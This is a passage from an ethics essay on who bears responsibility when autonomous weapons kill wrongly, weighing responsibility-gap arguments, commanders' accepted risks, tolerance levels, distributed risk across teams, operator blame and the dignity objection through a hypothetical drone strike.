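5. Some of its killings therefore leave nobody to blame.
6. In a just war, it must be possible to hold somebody responsible for the people killed.
7. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

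Matthias supports only the part of the argument that says there is a responsibility gap. He thinks society cannot do without learning machines and has to adapt its moral practice and laws. Sparrow adds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, and concludes that the weapons are wrong. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, notes that this claim is stronger than worries about such weapons spreading or states abusing them, because it would hold even if nobody abused them.

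Most replies accept that the machine cannot deserve blame. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that other people take seriously, and that a victim's family would not be satisfied if a robot were punished by being barred from playing chess online. If a machine could suffer in that way, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and an army would gain little by sending it to fight in a soldier's place.

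Matthias's argument needs only a machine whose behaviour changes with experience, while Sparrow's main case is a machine with something like its own aims and reasons. Sparrow accepts that existing weapons are closer to long-range artillery. Drone 4 doesn't fit his main case either, because its rules and target types are fixed. But Sparrow also thinks a version of the problem arises when a pilot relies on software to tell friend from enemy, which is much closer to the position of an officer who relies on the fusion node.

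Matthias's argument is also weaker if engineers stop Drone 4's software from learning during missions. They can then test the exact version that will fly, which gives them some of the foresight that the lift's manufacturer lacked.

### Commanders who accept a known risk

An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target, and people hold him responsible if they do. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) argues that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible in a similar way. He defines a commander as having control over an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, there is an order that would bring it about and the outcome would not occur without that order.

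The commander does not control whether Drone 4 hits a particular builder's lorry, because on a slightly different flight it might have selected another. But he does control whether the district's residents face the risk of a mistaken strike, because they face it only if he sends the drone. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that in almost all cases at least one person is plainly responsible for the decision to deploy.

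A commander can control a risk without knowing how large it is, and Himmelreich deliberately does not address foresight. If a local type of tarpaulin makes the detector wrong far more often than careful tests had shown, the commander chose to take a risk but had good reason to think it was smaller.

Matthias rejects statistical answers altogether. He argues that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, that does not settle who is responsible when one fails. But people blame a drunk driver for taking an unjustified risk, even though he could not have known which pedestrian he would hit. If a commander's risk was justified, he may owe the victims' families an explanation without deserving blame.

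Some of the disagreement is therefore about the word "responsible", which can mean having to explain oneself or being a fair target of resentment. A commander who deploys a weapon nearly always has to explain himself, so there is rarely a gap in the first sense, but there can still be nobody it is fair to blame. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that the debate corresponds to much older disputes about the importance of attitudes such as resentment.

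Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the commander for a choice the machine made. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not fully control but are too young to be blamed for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, find the comparison unconvincing because people do blame adults such as Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, for killings by the children they abducted and armed. Simpson and Müller consider it negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone not yet competent to use it. Their reply is strong when an army deploys a poorly tested drone, but it does not show that a commander is to blame when a well-tested one fails.

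### Accepting responsibility beforehand

Arkin and colleagues agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible, but they think people can settle who by accepting their share of responsibility before the mission. They answer Matthias with a design that allows no neural-network learning inside the ethical components and doesn't let learning change the rules during a mission.

But accepting responsibility does not give anyone more control. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, despite having done nothing wrong. Similarly, an officer who signs can be required to answer the families' questions, but signing does not make him blameworthy for a failure he had no way to prevent. Arkin and colleagues also assume that people can inspect what the robot "believes", and they leave learning robots out of that part of their argument. Drone 4's rules meet this condition,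 but its trained camera software does not.

Accepting a risk means most when the person can refuse it. A commander who can demand another month of tests, or keep the drone out of the city, has some control over the risk he accepts, while an operator who has to sign or lose his post has very little.

### Accidents without a culprit

Matthias himself accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost.

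Simpson and Müller develop this idea using what they call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system ought to have. A bridge, for example, should carry its declared load in ordinary weather. If it collapses under that load, the engineer, the inspector or a user may be to blame. If it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because making it stronger would have taken money from better uses.

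For a weapon, regulators would set the tolerance level, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the approved conditions of use. Simpson and Müller accept that if all of them do so, some civilian deaths could leave nobody to blame. As an illustration, they mention a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. But they require that civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human force, and that the risk be as low as technology allows.

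Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. He adds that if nobody can identify the people responsible for war crimes, nobody can prosecute them, and that this would have disastrous effects on how armies fight.

Himmelreich counts a case as a gap only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible, which helps to separate accidents from the cases that worry Sparrow. If a careful soldier could have mistaken the scaffolding poles for rocket tubes at dusk, the drone's mistake leaves no gap, because the soldier would not have been to blame either. But a soldier who knowingly attacked a man waving a white shirt in full daylight would have been to blame, so if the drone does this, there is a gap unless somebody was at fault for building, testing or deploying it.

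One death cannot show whether a weapon met its tolerance level. Simpson and Müller compare this with a malaria drug that should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. One hallucinating patient does not show that the drug exceeds that rate. Investigators therefore need records of many missions, including those on which nothing went wrong, before they can call a death an acceptable failure. Without them, a supplier could call every death an unlucky exception.

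### Small risks across a network

Schulzke (2013) argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command already divides responsibility between levels, so the weapon's creators and its civilian and military superiors can share it. This answers Sparrow well when several of them are at fault, because each careless person can deserve a great deal of blame, however many others share it.

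Blame is harder to assign when everyone has acted reasonably. Suppose ten teams supply the maps, sensors, software and orders for the lorry mission. Each team accepts a 1% chance that an error in its part will cause a wrongful strike, the lowest anyone can achieve for that part. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one team's error causes such a strike is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A commander who saw that figure would probably cancel the mission, but each team knows only its own 1% risk.

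If the strike kills the builders, blaming the team whose error happened to cause it would be unfair, because the other nine teams took the same risk. One answer is to hold the army as a whole responsible. It can apologise, pay compensation and change its methods even if none of its members deserves blame. This would probably not satisfy Sparrow, who wants individuals to answer for the deaths.

A better answer is to appoint somebody before the mission to estimate the combined risk, with access to every team's figures and the power to ground the drones. An appointee who never adds up the figures is at fault. If nobody appoints one, the leaders who assembled the network are at fault, since they could have foreseen that small risks add up. The families then have somebody to blame for running a mission with a risk of almost 10%, even if every team did its work well.

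Assigning responsibility is harder in a system of systems with several owners. The ally may refuse to reveal how often Drone 3's receiver makes mistakes. The appointed officer can then assume a cautious error rate or do without Drone 3, and can fairly be held responsible for that choice.

### What an ethical function changes

An ethical function narrows the responsibility gap when people have to write down choices that would otherwise go unrecorded. If the function approves a strike with 0.4 expected deaths and the strike kills four people, investigators can find out who set the limit at 1.0 and ask why. Matthias makes the related point that people can check and correct the facts and rules in older forms of AI as long as the program stores them as explicit symbols, which they cannot do with the numbers inside a neural network.

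The function is less help in assigning blame for perception errors, because the camera software gives no reason for assigning "launcher" a certainty of 0.93. Investigators can still ask who set the minimum at 0.90 and whether the tests justified it. This narrows the gap in responsibility, provided the people who made those choices knew what depended on them.

The function widens the responsibility gap if people treat its permission as a decision made for them. After a strike, the operator says the function permitted it, the designer says it was only meant to support an officer, and the commander says they trusted both. Each may have checked less carefully because they relied on the others. Even if all three are telling the truth, a court or a family may find it harder to decide who was at fault than if one officer had decided alone.

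Careful wording helps here, as it does in the log. An operator learns more from "No rule broken; stairwell not observed" than from "Strike permitted". The commander could also name the person who must decide what to do about anything the function has not checked, but this would help only if that person had enough time and information to decide.

### The operator closest to the missile

When a strike goes wrong, the operator is the easiest person to blame because his name is on the approval and he had a button that could have stopped the missile. Sparrow warns that the demand to hold somebody responsible may lead to a "grave injustice" against an army's own officers. He means commanders who order the use of autonomous weapons, but the danger is at least as great for the operator, who usually had less say in how the network worked.

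An operator who has 17 seconds for a review that takes 30 does not have enough control to deserve blame for missing something. Putting him in the loop can hide the gap in responsibility, because every strike now has a person's name attached to it. The people who gave him too little time may then escape attention, and the next operator will face the same problem.

Investigators could test whether it is fair to blame an operator by replaying the recorded mission for 20 other trained operators, with the same screens, workload and time limit. If 18 of them also let the strike go ahead, the problem is very unlikely to be the original operator's carelessness, but if 18 stop it, he has more to explain. The test is imperfect because people in an exercise know they are being watched and may be more alert than at the end of a night shift.

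If the test clears the operator, somebody else may still be to blame. An officer decided that one person should supervise four drones, and an engineer chose how long the software would wait. If they knew a proper review took 30 seconds, they could foresee the failure better than the operator. But if the operator had time to look and chose not to, he still deserves blame, however badly others designed his job.

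### Whether killing by machine wrongs the victim

Suppose the lorry really is a launcher, the two men in its cab are soldiers, and nobody else is nearby. Drone 4 finds them on its own, every rule permits the strike, and the commander accepts full responsibility. Some critics would still object that the strike wrongs the two men, because no person considered them or had the chance to show mercy before they died.

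Sparrow (2007) linked respect to responsibility, arguing that an army treats its enemies "like vermin" if nobody can answer for their deaths. That objection does not apply when a commander answers for them. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow returned to the ethical case against autonomous weapons. According to a published reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), his argument depends on the claim that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted weapons, fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect.

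The reply is that this contrast is illusory. An artillery crew that fires at a map square 20 kilometres away, for example, does not see the people there or consider them one by one. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) likewise treats AI as the latest step in a long history of weapons that put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it. Defenders of the dignity objection could answer that the gun crew has at least chosen the place and time, while Drone 4's software sorts individual people into those who live and those who die. They could also condemn some artillery fire for the same reason, but then their objection would no longer be specifically about machines.

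The strongest reply concerns the people who should not die at all. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians by mistake, the residents of the flats would have good reason to prefer them, whatever they thought of machines. Simpson and Müller make this argument without simply adding up deaths, because they think it is wrong to put some people in greater danger so that others are safer. They illustrate the difference with 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, which gives 40 expected deaths:

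| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Some people put in more danger | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

The policy with 11 deaths saves more lives than the equal reduction, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before. The policy with 10 deaths makes everyone safer, though some gain more than others. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble this policy, with no risk to the attacking side's soldiers and less risk to civilians on the other side than they face from human soldiers.

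An average can hide a failure to meet that condition. Suppose human soldiers would wrongly kill 10 of a district's 10,000 residents, with the same risk for everyone, and machines would wrongly kill 6. If 3 of those 6 came from a group of 500 residents whose crutches the software tends to mistake for rifles, each member of that group would be six times as likely to be killed by the machines as by human soldiers. Using the machines would save four lives overall but would still be unfair to those 500 people by Simpson and Müller's standard.

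Those who defend the weapons by counting lives must assume that machines will make fewer wrongful attacks, which Simpson and Müller call a deep and difficult question. They must also assume that armies won't attack more often because losing machines is easier to accept. If wrongful deaths fall from ten to six per 1,000 strikes but the number of strikes doubles to 2,000, total deaths rise from ten to 12. Finally, they must assume that no better option exists, such as human soldiers with an ethical function that also checks their decisions.

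Those who object to these weapons on grounds of dignity must assume that human soldiers, even when firing from far away, give their victims a kind of respect that a machine cannot. If they want to ban the weapons outright, they must also accept that more people may die. They can reduce that risk by objecting only to machines that select people as targets and allowing those that shoot down incoming rockets.
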